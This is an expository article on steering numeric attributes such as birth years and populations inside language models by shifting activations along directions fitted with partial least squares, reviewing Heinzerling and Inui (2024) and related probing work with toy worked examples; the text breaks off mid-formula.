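# Steering birth years, populations and other numeric attributes inside language models

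## What is shifted, and what would count as success

Many of the facts that language models can output about people and places are numbers, such as a birth year, a town's population or a height above sea level. Steering such a number means changing the model's internal state while it runs, without retraining, so that it answers the same question with a different value. The clearest example is in Heinzerling and Inui's *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024). They asked Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with about 13 billion parameters, in what year the philosopher Karl Popper was born, and it correctly answered 1902. When they added increasingly large shifts to the internal state around Popper's name, the answer changed to 1929, then 1957, then 1968.

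These later answers are false, but the aim was never to make the model more accurate. The order is interesting because birth years appeared in the training text only as scattered mentions, yet the model's internal state appears to contain something like a timeline, and pushing the state along it moves the answer. Saying that the model contains a timeline could mean several different things, some much easier to establish than others.

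### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using that vector and those of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. In Llama 2 13B, an activation has 5,120 numbers, so it is a point in 5,120-dimensional space.

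A direction is a vector $u$ in that space. The dot product $x \cdot u$ (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists) measures how far an activation $x$ lies along $u$. Replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha u$ moves the activation along $u$ by a signed amount $\alpha$, called the edit weight.

In a toy example with two numbers per activation instead of 5,120, let $x = (3, 1)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, a vector of length one. The measurement is the dot product $x \cdot u = 2.6$. Adding $u$ with edit weight 2 changes the activation to $(4.2, 2.6)$ and the measurement to 4.6. The measurement would rise by exactly 2 for any $x$, because $u$ has length one. Whether the model's answer also changes depends on what the later layers do with the altered activation, which only an experiment can show.

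A subspace is the set of points that combinations of a few directions can reach. Heinzerling and Inui find theirs with partial least squares (PLS), a regression that picks out the few directions in the activations that covary most with a target value, and they then push along one direction at a time. (They also call a whole subspace a "direction" for short, which can confuse anyone who goes from the definitions to the paper.)

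A numeric property is a kind of quantity, such as birth year. A numeric attribute is one entity's value of that property, such as 1902 for Popper. The expressed value is the number the model gives when asked, whether or not it is true.

### Reading, moving, moving in order

The weakest claim is that a researcher can read the value from the activations, and by the end of 2023 there was already good evidence for it. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names through the Llama 2 models, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes, which are regressions that predict a number from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. On names the probes had not seen, those fitted to the largest model reached an $R^2$ of 0.91 for the latitude and longitude of places around the world, 0.84 for the death years of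 historical figures, and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average.) For places within New York City, many of them obscure, it was only 0.36. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks hardly improved these results, which suggests that a weighted sum captures most of the information that can be read from the activations.

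A probe may predict a numeric attribute well even if the model doesn't represent it as a number line. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of a model that has a feature for each country but no map. A probe could learn to match each country's feature to a latitude and place every town at the centre of its country. The geography would then come entirely from the researcher's labels. When they withheld whole countries from the probe's training, its errors roughly doubled but stayed well below chance level. They take this as weak evidence against the country-by-country explanation, but say it doesn't rule it out.

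A readable value also need not affect the model's output. Heinzerling and Inui point out that if different prompts produce different activations, then everything in the prompt is in principle extractable, and the only question is how easily. The claim that shifting the activations changes the expressed value is therefore separate, and testing it requires an intervention. Gurnee and Tegmark had done this on a small scale, fixing a single neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model at a range of values while the model completed the publication date of a song, a film and a book. The predicted decade changed in all three cases. Heinzerling and Inui intervened along fitted directions, for several numeric properties and in several models.

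The strongest claim is that the expressed value changes monotonically with the edit weight, so that positive weights make the birth year later, negative weights make it earlier, and larger weights move it further. An intervention can easily change the answer without achieving this. For example, one of the other birth-year directions moves Popper's birth year back to 1619, but a larger weight of the same sign brings it up again to 1888. A monotone response is evidence of success only if the answer changes, since a model that answered 1902 at every edit weight would also never move the wrong way.

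Researchers often use one name for all of this, the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the idea that models represent concepts as directions. This name covers distinct claims, and in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) separated three senses of "linear". In the subspace sense, the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". In the measurement sense, a weighted sum of the activation predicts the concept, such as whether a text is English or French. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept in the output, so that the next word becomes "queen" instead of "king". They said it was unclear how these senses relate or which was the right one.

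Later theoretical work draws more distinctions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the reading side into storage and recovery, because a model can store features linearly even when a linear readout cannot recover them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family". A high $R^2$ for birth years is therefore a reason to try a shift, but it does not guarantee what the shift will do.

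### Two definitions, and why the first cannot hold as written

Heinzerling and Inui try to define an ordered representation precisely. Here $q_i$ is entity $i$'s value of the property and $x_i$ is the entity's activation. The cone of a vector $v$ is the set of its positive multiples, $\text{Cone}(v) = \{\alpha v : \alpha > 0\}$, which form a ray from the origin in the direction of $v$.

Definition 1 (linear representation). A model represents a numeric property linearly if, for all pairs $i, j$ with $q_i \neq q_j$, there exists a steering vector $u$ such that

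$$x_i - x_j \in \text{Cone}(u).$$

Definition 2 (monotonic representation). A model represents the property monotonically if it represents it linearly in $\text{Cone}(u)$ and, for all triples $h, i, j$ with $q_h > q_i > q_j$,

$$x_h - x_j = \alpha_{hj} u \quad \text{and} \quad x_i - x_j = \alpha_{ij} u \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \alpha_{hj} > \alpha_{ij}.$$

In Definition 2, the step along $u$ gets longer as the gap in rank grows. Definition 1's condition is empty if each pair may have its own $u$, since $u = x_i - x_j$ always works when the two activations differ. Presumably one $u$ has to serve for every pair, as Definition 2 assumes, but then any two people with different birth years violate the condition. Suppose $x_i - x_j = \alpha u$ with $\alpha > 0$. Because $q_i \neq q_j$ is symmetric, the pair must also pass in reverse order, but $x_j - x_i = -\alpha u$ lies on the opposite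 ray, outside the cone.

This probably happened because the definition adapts one from *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), which deals with concepts that are either on or off. The original definition covers only counterfactual pairs, which differ in one concept and agree in all others, and it always subtracts in the same order, "on" minus "off". So "queen" minus "king" has to point the same way as "woman" minus "man", but the condition does not cover "king" minus "queen". The version for numbers extends the condition to all pairs with different values, and drops both the fixed order and the requirement that everything else be equal.

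The order is easy to restore. One way is to require the condition only when $q_i > q_j$. Definition 2 is then redundant, because $\alpha_{hj} = \alpha_{hi} + \alpha_{ij}$ and all three are positive, so $\alpha_{hj} > \alpha_{ij}$. Another is to replace the one-sided cone with the whole line through $u$ and use Definition 2 to impose the order. This seems closer to the intention, since Heinzerling and Inui introduce Definition 2 precisely because Definition 1 doesn't specify an order.

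Losing "everything else equal" is the more serious problem, because under either repair all the activations have to lie on a single straight line. The sample of people includes the actress Nina Foch, born in 1924, and the novelist Gabriel García Márquez, born in 1927. On the repaired definition, their activations could differ only by a step along the birth-year direction, so they could not separately encode her films or his novels. Similarly, if the definition held for both population and elevation in the activations for bare town names, both properties would have to order the towns along the same line. The ranking by population would then match the ranking by elevation or its reverse, which is not true of real towns.

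A more believable picture is

$$x_i = c + f(q_i)\,u + r_i,$$

where $c$ is common to all entities, $f$ rises with the value, and $r_i$ holds everything else about entity $i$. The difference between two people is then a step along $u$ plus $r_i - r_j$, and the second part may well be the larger. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) builds in the same assumption, treating the difference between any two representations as a weighted sum of many concept directions. It also explains why nobody should steer with the difference between one early-born and one late-born person. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) makes the argument for true and false answers: a single pair's difference brings other concepts along with it, whereas a mean over many pairs lets them wash out. A regression over a thousand people does a similar job for birth years, provided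 that the other concepts do not themselves vary with birth year.

### The claim that the experiments test

The flaw in the definitions matters less than it might because the experiments do not test those definitions. Heinzerling and Inui take one entity at a time and make a series of altered copies of its activation, $x + \alpha_1 u$, $x + \alpha_2 u, \ldots$ These copies differ only along $u$, so they lie on a line by construction. Everything else about Popper stays fixed, which artificially restores the "all else equal" condition. They then ask the model the question once per copy and record the answers.

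Writing $y(\alpha)$ for the expressed value after a push of edit weight $\alpha$, the tested claim is that

$$\alpha < \alpha' \;\Rightarrow\; y(\alpha) \leq y(\alpha'),$$

with the answer actually moving somewhere along the way. Heinzerling and Inui score each series with a Spearman correlation between edit weight and expressed value, a correlation of ranks that ignores the size of the steps. It is a lenient score. A series can do well with a few steps in the wrong direction, and one that leaps two centuries at once can do as well as one that climbs year by year. They do describe their intuition as small pushes making small changes and large pushes large ones, but a rank correlation checks only the ordering in that.

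Success on this test would show that the later layers respond to $u$ in an orderly way, but not that the real difference between Popper and someone born in 1957 lies along $u$, since the researchers built the altered activations and the model may never produce them by itself. Failure is also ambiguous. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats failed steering as a sign of where a linear description stops being accurate, and suggests several possible causes: other concepts mixed into the direction, a direction that rotates from one context to another, or a representation that was never linear.

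### One direction for all quantities, or one for each

Suppose the push works for birth years and a similar push works for populations. Are these two directions, or one direction found twice?

On one view there is a shared magnitude direction, which means something like "smaller" at one end and "larger" at the other. The question in the prompt then determines whether "larger" comes out as a later year, a bigger town or a higher mountain. The rival view gives each property its own direction, so that a push along the birth-year direction changes birth years and leaves populations alone. A simple way to write down both, and everything between them, is

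$$u_p = a_p\, m + b_p\, s_p,$$

where $u_p$ is the direction that works for property $p$, $m$ is a magnitude component common to all properties, and $s_p$ is a component that affects only $p$. The shared view sets every $b_p$ to zero, and the separate view sets every $a_p$ to zero. The mixed answer has both at work, in proportions that could differ between properties and between models.

Heinzerling and Inui lean towards the shared answer for Llama 2 7B and the mixed one for the larger 13B, because pushing along one property's direction also changed the expressed values of others. They consider this explanation plausible but say it needs more work. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) started from these side effects in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* and explicitly hypothesized sharing, with numeric attributes occupying overlapping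 subspaces according to magnitude.

Gurnee and Tegmark had already found a narrower kind of sharing. A location probe still worked reasonably well on a type of place it had not been trained on, such as natural landmarks. But that result covers one property across several kinds of entity, so it doesn't show whether the representations of latitude and population have anything in common.

Side effects alone cannot show whether different attributes share a magnitude code. Someone born fifty years later probably also died later, so a death year that follows a shifted birth year might reflect a shared code, or it might just reflect how long people live. Even if a shared direction exists, its units are unknown. Heinzerling and Inui ask whether a shift that raises a birth year by 100 years, which is a large change for a birth year, would raise a town's elevation by 100 metres, the same number, or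 by 1,000 metres, a comparably large change.

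## Finding the direction for one property

To find the direction, a researcher fits a standard regression to a table in which each row pairs one entity's activation with a number. What the direction means depends mostly on how the researcher fills in the table.

### Building the table

Heinzerling and Inui chose six of the most frequent numeric properties in Wikidata, a free database of facts linked to Wikipedia: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they drew 1,000 entities at random from the most popular tenth. They measured popularity by averaging an entity's rank by number of Wikidata links and its rank by length of Wikipedia article. The data include some unsuitable entries, such as a death year of 2263 for Spock, a fictional character from *Star Trek*, and a population for "Lebanese", which is not a place.

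The researchers put each name into a fixed question, such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?" or "What is the population of Akhisar?", ran the model, and saved the activation at the last token of the name. An activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. At the end of "Foch", the model has processed "In what year was Nina Foch" but not "born", whereas at the end of "Akhisar" it has processed "population". A town's activation may therefore reflect the question as well as the town, and the same town has a different activation in the elevation question ("How high is Akhisar?").

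They took the activation about 30% of the way through the layers, roughly layer 12 of 40 in Llama 2 13B. They chose this depth through a quick search, using only birth year and Llama 2 7B, for the place where shifts moved the answer most consistently. They then used it for every property and model, and acknowledge that a fuller search would probably find better places.

The best layer for steering may not be the best for prediction. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) chose layer 8 for birth years by comparing the effects of interventions. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) chose layer 24 for death years by comparing how well regressions predicted them. A likely reason for the difference is that by layer 24 the model has already copied the relevant information from the name to later tokens in the prompt, so changing the name's activations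 at that layer comes too late.

### The stated number or the true one

Heinzerling and Inui used the expressed value as the number in each row, which is the natural target for steering. If the model answers 1921 for a woman born in 1874, whatever leads to that answer is presumably in her activation, and labelling the activation 1874 would pull the fitted direction away from what controls the output.

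The true value is better for finding out what information the activations hold, because a model may hold a fact that it fails to state. It also gives every model the same target and allows comparison with representations that can't answer questions. It is safer when many of the model's answers are guesses. If a model answers 1950 for every obscure person, a regression trained on those answers will find a direction that partly tracks obscurity. Choosing popular entities keeps this problem small, but doesn't show whether the direction works for less popular ones.

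*Pretty Linear Liars* uses true birth years, with 8,000 prompts built on the 2024 data. The paper uses this setting because a direction that steers birth years is already known to exist there. If a fitted direction fails to steer, the failure must come from the fitting method.

### Partial least squares

With 1,000 people and 5,120 numbers per activation, ordinary least squares can fit the birth years exactly in infinitely many ways. It could fit even randomly reassigned birth years exactly, and still be useless for predicting a new person's. A workable method has to restrict the search, and PLS does so by building the prediction from a few directions, found one at a time.

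Subtract the average activation from every activation and the average target from every target. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the centred activations $x_i$, and $y$ the list of centred targets $y_i$. For a unit vector $w$, the list $Xw$ holds each entity's measurement along $w$, called its score. The first PLS direction is the one whose scores have the largest covariance with the targets. That covariance is

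$$\frac{1}{n}\,(Xw)^\top y = \frac{1}{n}\, w \cdot (X^\top y),$$

which is a dot product between $w$ and a fixed vector. Among vectors of length one, the dot product is largest for the one that points the same way as the fixed vector, so

$$w_1 = \frac{X^\top y}{\lVert X^\top y \rVert}, \qquad X^\top y = \sum_i y_i\, x_i .$$

In words, add up the activations of the people born later than average, subtract those of the people born earlier, weight each by how far the birth year is from the average, and rescale the result to length one. (The scikit-learn software that Heinzerling and Inui used also divides each activation dimension by its standard deviation, unless the user switches this off.)

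To find the next direction, PLS first removes what the first one has accounted for, a step called deflation. With $t_1 = Xw_1$ for the scores, compute

$$p_1 = \frac{X^\top t_1}{t_1^\top t_1}, \qquad c_1 = \frac{y^\top t_1}{t_1^\top t_1},$$

and replace $X$ with $X - t_1 p_1^\top$ and $y$ with $y - c_1 t_1$. Here $p_1$, the loading, is the average change in the activation that goes with a rise of one in the score, and $c_1$ is the corresponding change in the target. Applying the formula for $w_1$ to what remains gives $w_2$, and so on.

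After $k$ rounds the predicted target is $c_1 t_1 + \dots + c_k t_k$. This can always be rewritten as a single weighted sum of the original activation's entries, $x \cdot \beta$, so the fit predicts the value from one direction, $\beta$, however many components it uses.

### An example with four people

Take four invented people and a model with two numbers per activation. Ada and Dan are actors, Ben and Cleo are scientists.

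| Person | Birth year | Activation | Centred year | Centred activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1900 | (1, 9) | −30 | (−2, 4) |
| Ben | 1920 | (1, 1) | −10 | (−2, −4) |
| Cleo | 1940 | (3, 1) | 10 | (0, −4) |
| Dan | 1960 | (7, 9) | 30 | (4, 4) |

The first dimension rises by one with each decade of birth, but being an actor also adds one to it and being a scientist subtracts one. The second dimension depends only on profession.

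For the first dimension, the sum of centred year times centred activation is $60 + 20 + 0 + 120 = 200$. For the second it is $-120 + 40 - 40 + 120 = 0$. So $w_1 = (1, 0)$, and the scores are the first dimension, $(-2, -2, 0, 4)$. Each unit of score corresponds to $c_1 = 200/24 \approx 8.3$ years, and the predicted birth years are 1913, 1913, 1930 and 1963. The $R^2$ is 0.83. Ada and Ben get the same predicted year despite being born 20 years apart, because acting has raised Ada's score.

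Deflation with the loading $p_1 = (1, 2/3)$ leaves zeros in the first dimension and $(5.3, -2.7, -4, 1.3)$ in the second. The remaining errors in the years are $(-13.3, 6.7, 10, -3.3)$. These two lists run in opposite directions, so $w_2 = (0, -1)$, and adding this second component makes the fit exact. The complete formula is 10 times the first centred dimension minus 2.5 times the second, so its direction is $(4, -1)$.

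The second component contains no information about birth year by itself, but it improves the prediction because subtracting it removes the effect of profession from the first dimension. A component can therefore improve the prediction a good deal and still be the wrong direction to push along. In this example, pushing along the second component would only make someone more of a scientist.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the most common alternative, would do badly here because it finds the directions along which the activations vary most without using the targets. Its first component, about $(0.33, 0.94)$, mostly reflects profession. This component captures 79% of the variance in the activations, but a regression on it predicts birth years with an $R^2$ of only 0.03.

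Ridge regression, which Gurnee and Tegmark used, keeps all the dimensions and adds a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\beta = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

With no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the direction in the example is $(4, -1)$. With $\lambda = 96$ it is $(10, -1)$, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches $(1, 0)$, the first PLS direction. This holds in general because, for a large enough penalty, the inverse matrix is almost a multiple of the identity, so the direction is almost that of $X^\top y$.

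The direction $(4, -1)$ is best for prediction but worse than $(1, 0)$ for steering, because a push along it makes the person younger and also less of an actor. *Pretty Linear Liars* argues that in real models, too, probes fitted without a penalty tend to favour features that turn out unfaithful under intervention. The toy example shows one way this could happen. The first PLS direction has a weakness too, because $X^\top y$ would have tilted towards acting if most of the actors in the sample had been born late.

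### The fits from 2024

Heinzerling and Inui fitted PLS models with increasing numbers of components and recorded $R^2$ for each. They did this for Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, all of which are open models. The table gives the best $R^2$ for each property and, in brackets, the number of components that reached 95% of it.

| Property | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B |
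|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 (4) | 0.90 (6) | 0.89 (3) | 0.75 (2) |
| Death year | 0.84 (4) | 0.82 (4) | 0.80 (3) | 0.61 (2) |
| Latitude | 0.82 (5) | 0.83 (5) | 0.79 (4) | 0.67 (3) |
| Longitude | 0.79 (6) | 0.83 (5) | 0.78 (5) | 0.74 (5) |
| Population | 0.79 (4) | 0.73 (4) | 0.76 (4) | 0.67 (3) |
| Elevation | 0.43 (2) | 0.37 (2) | 0.41 (3) | 0.23 (2) |

For Llama 2 13B, the birth-year fit peaked at 0.91 with seven components, and the fit for every other property except elevation reached at least 0.79. Across all four models, two to six components gave 95% of the maximum fit, and two or three gave 80%. A regression on PCA components needed an estimated 50 to 100.

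These $R^2$ scores must come from entities left out of the fit, because they peak and then fall as components are added. On the entities used for fitting, adding components can only raise $R^2$.

Elevation is a clear exception in every model. Inaccurate recall of the true heights can't be the whole explanation, because the targets were the models' own answers. Those answers may have been erratic guesses that don't depend on any feature of the town's activation, or the information may be elsewhere in the prompt. The fits don't distinguish between these two explanations.

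Heinzerling and Inui also ran two controls, one with the targets shuffled so that each activation got some other entity's number, and one with random vectors in place of the activations. Neither PLS nor PCA found a predictive subspace in either case. This rules out the possibility that a flexible regression on thousands of dimensions would find a "birth-year direction" in any data, but it doesn't show what the regression detected in the real activations.

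They conclude that a property occupies a subspace of two to six dimensions. That reasonably describes the subspace PLS uses, but it probably overstates how many dimensions encode the value itself. In the four-person example, birth year moved the activation along only one direction, but PLS needed a second component to cancel the effect of profession.

Heinzerling and Inui caution that these subspaces may not be as small as they seem, because activations may use far fewer than their nominal number of dimensions. Estimates for other language models range from about 10 to 70. If Llama 2 7B used only 10, their finding that a 10-dimensional subspace contains all its latitude information would be trivial.

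### Raw or logarithmic targets

Populations differ by factors of thousands, so the largest ones mostly determine the fit of a regression on raw populations. Heinzerling and Inui mention no transformation, so they presumably used raw values.

The ten populations in their published data sample, for example, range from 8,914 for Plön, a town in northern Germany, to 8,000,000 for "Lebanese". The second largest is 3,665,958, for Tripura, an Indian state, and the average is about 1.34 million. The largest value accounts for 73% of the total squared deviation from the average, and the largest two for 82%. A formula that gave those two correctly and assigned 218,000 to the other eight would have an $R^2$ of 0.98, even though it would give Plön the same population as High Wycombe, which has 120,256 people.

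The PLS direction has the same problem, since $X^\top y$ weights each activation by its centred target. With population in millions, the weight is 6.66 for "Lebanese", −1.33 for Plön and −1.22 for High Wycombe. The first direction from such a sample would separate a couple of countries and states from everything else, so a direction could have an $R^2$ of 0.79 for population and still barely rank towns.

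Taking logarithms fixes most of this. In the same sample, the largest value then accounts for 31% of the squared deviation, and the two smallest towns together account for 33%. With a logarithmic target, equal steps along the direction also correspond to multiplying the population by the same factor. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) used ridge regression to fit the base-2 logarithm of written numbers in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*.

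Taking the logarithm doesn't always help. Southern latitudes and elevations below sea level are negative, so they have no real logarithm. For modern birth years it makes almost no difference, because the logarithm is nearly a straight line between 1800 and 2000. It also isn't always the best match for the activations. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) compared four ways of recovering numbers from the vectors that models assign to number tokens, and one based on sine waves consistently beat a log-linear one.

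Outliers cause a different problem for years. The colour scale in Heinzerling and Inui's plot of birth years runs from −3760 to 2468, but its intermediate marks are at 1832, 1905, 1937 and 1962. If the average is near 1900, one person recorded as born in −3760 contributes as much squared deviation as roughly 12,000 people born 50 years from the average. Limiting the range avoids this, and *Pretty Linear Liars* keeps only people born between 1900 and 1999. Another option is to replace each value with its rank, which would suit a method that is later tested only on the order of the answers.

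### How the model spaces the values

A fit to raw values can also misrepresent how the model spaces numbers. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested whether models place numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale, as people are thought to do, with small numbers far apart and large ones crowded together. Each prompt contained three random numbers, each followed by an equals sign and the same number again, and ended with a fourth number and an equals sign. When the model correctly repeated the fourth number, they saved the activation at the last equals sign. The numbers came from groups around 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, plus the numbers from 1 to 20.

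They reduced the activations to one dimension, using PCA or PLS with the raw number as target, and computed an index $\beta$, the ratio of each gap between successive groups to the gap before it. A linear scale would give $\beta = 10$, because each gap between the actual numbers is ten times the one before. A logarithmic scale would give $\beta = 1$, and a lower value means more compression than a logarithmic scale.

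With PCA, $\beta$ was 0.83 for Llama 2 7B, 0.54 for Pythia 2.8B and 1.05 for Mistral 7B. With PLS, it was 2.62, 4.65 and 14.87 respectively. AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute the difference to supervision. PLS finds the projection that covaries most with the raw numbers, which stretches the large values apart. PCA doesn't use the numbers, so it preserves more of the original spacing. They suggest that studies supporting linear representations, including the 2024 work, may have missed a global curve because they covered narrow ranges of values.

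The explanation is convincing, but their conclusion that only PCA reveals the compression seems too strong. A $\beta$ of 2.62 is still far below 10, the value for even spacing. It corresponds to a projection that grows roughly like the number raised to the power 0.42, so PLS hid only part of the compression in Llama 2 7B. Only Mistral's $\beta$ indicated even spacing or beyond, and its uncertainty was very large (a standard deviation of 8.28).

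A more serious doubt is that the compression may reflect the length of the numbers, because the number of digits grows logarithmically with value. AlQuabeh and colleagues tested this by running the same analysis on random letter strings of matching lengths. In Llama 2 7B, PCA ordered the letter strings poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.45 against 0.97 for numbers. But in Pythia it ordered them well (0.89), with a $\beta$ of 0.53, almost the same as for numbers. The compression in Pythia could therefore be mostly an effect of length.

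Their evidence on birth years and populations is thinner. They used only PLS on two newer Llama models and discarded wrong answers, so the true and expressed values are the same. For Llama 3.1 8B, the birth-year projection had a rank correlation of 0.84 and a $\beta$ of 0.50, which they read as strong compression. They computed that $\beta$ from four "equally sized groups", and if this means equal numbers of people, the result is hard to interpret. The earliest quarter of a typical sample spans centuries and the latest only a few decades, so the gaps between groups would shrink even along an even timeline. For populations, the rank correlation was only about 0.6 in both models, and they consider $\beta$ unreliable.

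A PLS fit therefore doesn't reliably show how the model spaces values, and it is still unclear how models space populations in particular. A compressed scale is still ordered, so it makes sense to search for a direction that moves the answer in order, though there is reason to expect steps of very uneven size.

### Static word vectors predict much of this too

A more basic objection is that these values can be predicted without a language model. Barenholtz repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's regressions with static word vectors, an older method that assigns each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors.

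On tens of thousands of places and historical figures, these averages predicted coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with 0.42 to 0.57. Activations from Llama 2 7B did much better, at about 0.87 and 0.78. But two people with the same name get the same average. Barenholtz used static vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles, which identify the person or place in advance. These reached 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, compared with about 0.9 and 0.82 for Llama 2 7B on the same items.

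This is probably because people of the same century share a vocabulary, as do places in the same country. A formula given only each figure's true century reaches an $R^2$ of 1.00 after rounding, because the sample spans almost 2,800 years. Within a century, none of the representations, including Llama's, put people in a meaningful order (correlations were at most 0.14). When Barenholtz removed from Llama's activations everything a linear map could predict from the century, the $R^2$ for year of death fell to zero.

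This undermines the inference from "a regression predicts the value" to "the model has a timeline". It also shows that the 2024 controls exclude little. Word vectors would presumably pass them too, since shuffling the labels also destroys the link between vocabulary and century. Barenholtz didn't test birth years, populations or elevations. But he cites earlier regressions that predicted the populations of countries and cities from word vectors, and there is no obvious reason why birth years should differ from death years.

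He does not conclude that language models lack such representations. The article vectors have an unfair advantage, since the entity is already identified and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the data. Llama was also much more accurate on places, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km. When he held out whole periods of history, Llama still predicted death years a little better than guessing the average ($R^2$ of 0.19), while the static vectors did worse than that guess.

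The objection doesn't apply to the interventions, as Barenholtz himself says. A static vector produces no answer that a shift could change, and Popper's move from 1902 to 1968 stayed within a single century, where the regressions on death years had almost no predictive power. But the objection does affect how to interpret a successful shift. The fitted direction may track an era's general character, including its names, professions and events, with birth year as one part. Pushing along it would then make Popper resemble a person of the 1960s in many respects, and the model would give a later birth year without representing the number separately.

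## Applying the shift and reading the answer

A fitted direction is only a guess about what will change the model's answer, and testing it takes one run of the model per edit weight. For one direction $u$ and one person, Heinzerling and Inui ran the test as follows.

1. Write the question and add an instruction: "In what year was Karl Popper born? One word answer only."
2. Choose 80 edit weights that span a range from negative to positive.
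3. For each edit weight $\alpha$, run the model on the question, adding $\alpha u$ to the activations of up to four tokens in five neighbouring layers.
4. Let the model answer, and convert its text into a number.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the 80 edit weights and the 80 numbers.

They repeated this for 100 people left out of the regression and averaged the correlations. Testing one direction on one property therefore takes 8,000 answers.

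The instruction in step 1 keeps the model from writing a sentence around the number, but some answers are still longer than one word, such as "7.5 billion". The conversion in step 4 has to handle these, because a program that kept only the digits would rank 7.5 billion below 12,000.

### Where the shift goes

Heinzerling and Inui used one quick search, on birth year in Llama 2 7B, to choose both the layer for the regression and the place to apply the shift. They tried six depths and several tokens, and scored each combination by how well the edit weight correlated with the change in the answer. At the last token of the name, the score was 0.99 at depths of 20% and 40%, 0.94 at 60%, 0.89 at 80% and zero at the final layer. The next token, "born", scored about as well up to 60% but only 0.46 at 80%. Heinzerling and Inui chose the last token of the name, at a depth midway between the two best.

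The zero at the final layer is unavoidable, because no later layer remains to carry information from the name to the end of the prompt. The 0.89 at 80% is more surprising, because a shift there should do nothing if the model has already finished copying the birth year out of the name. Some copying apparently continues after that point, though a rank correlation doesn't measure how far the year moved.

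These scores are also higher than the 0.82 that the same model averaged for birth year in the main experiment. The search presumably used few people or averaged their answers before computing the correlation, which would hide reversals in individual series.

Changing an activation in a single layer often has less effect than expected because later layers partly undo the change, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. The model also builds up its information about a name over several layers, so a layer without the shift may restore the original year. Heinzerling and Inui therefore added the shift to the chosen layer and the two layers on either side of it. Earlier work on editing facts had used five layers on either side, but two worked better here.

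They also widened the shift across tokens, to as many as two before the last token of the name and one after it. The token after the name is "born" in the Popper question and the question mark in "What is the population of Zittau?" So part of the shift falls outside the name, on a token where the model has already processed most or all of the question.

The true size of the shift is uncertain because it is applied across a window of five layers. Each layer adds its update to the vector it receives, so a shift added in one layer is still present in the next. If the procedure adds $\alpha u$ again in each layer, the total could approach $5\alpha u$. If it overwrites each activation with its original value plus $\alpha u$, the shift stays at $\alpha u$. The paper's description fits both readings. The difference matters when comparing the shift with the natural distance between two people's activations.

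### How far to push, and which vector to add

Heinzerling and Inui say they had no principled method for choosing the range of edit weights. They used the minimum and maximum "PLS loadings" in the training data, explaining that this covers the range of the activations' projections onto the direction. But those projections are the scores, which have one number per entity, whereas a component's loadings have one number per dimension of the activation.

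They almost certainly meant the scores. In their plot for Llama 2 13B, scores on the first birth-year component span at least −20 to 20. A loading vector of length one with 5,120 entries would have typical entries of about 0.014, and shifts that small seem unlikely to move a birth year by decades.

When scores set the limits on the edit weight, the largest weight moves an average person to about where the most extreme person in the sample is, and moves someone already near that extreme well beyond it. The published tables rescale the range to run from −1 to 1, so an edit weight of 1 can mean a different length of shift in each component.

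The choice of vector is also open, because PLS produces three for each component. The weight vector $w_k$ gives the scores when applied to the deflated activations, and the rotation $r_k$ gives the same scores when applied to the original ones. The loading $p_k$ is the average change in the activation per unit of score.

The four-person example from the previous section shows how much these vectors can differ. For the first component, the weight and the rotation are both $(1, 0)$, but the loading is $(1, 2/3)$. For the second component, the weight is $(0, -1)$ and the rotation is $(2/3, -1)$. Ben is a scientist born in 1920, with the activation $(1, 1)$. Adding the first weight vector twice gives $(3, 1)$, which is the activation of Cleo, a scientist born in 1940. Adding the first loading twice gives $(3, 2.3)$, which also moves him towards the actors. The loading includes whatever tends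 to accompany a high score in the sample, so adding it can change other attributes along with the birth year.

Heinzerling and Inui refer only to the directions "found by PLS". They write the scores as $XW$ and call $W$ the weights, but beyond the first component this formula is exact only if $W$ contains the rotations. Readers would have to check the released code to learn which vector was added, and whether the software divided each activation dimension by its standard deviation before fitting. If it did, the direction has to be converted back to the original units before it is added to a raw activation. Otherwise the shift is far too large, relative to natural variation, in the dimensions that vary least.

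### Probing and steering favour different directions

A related question is whether to push along the direction that predicts best. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used two yes-or-no concepts: whether an answer is true, and whether a review is positive. Their starting point was the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, the average activation of the "yes" examples minus that of the "no" examples. They then built a family of directions from it,

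$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu,$$

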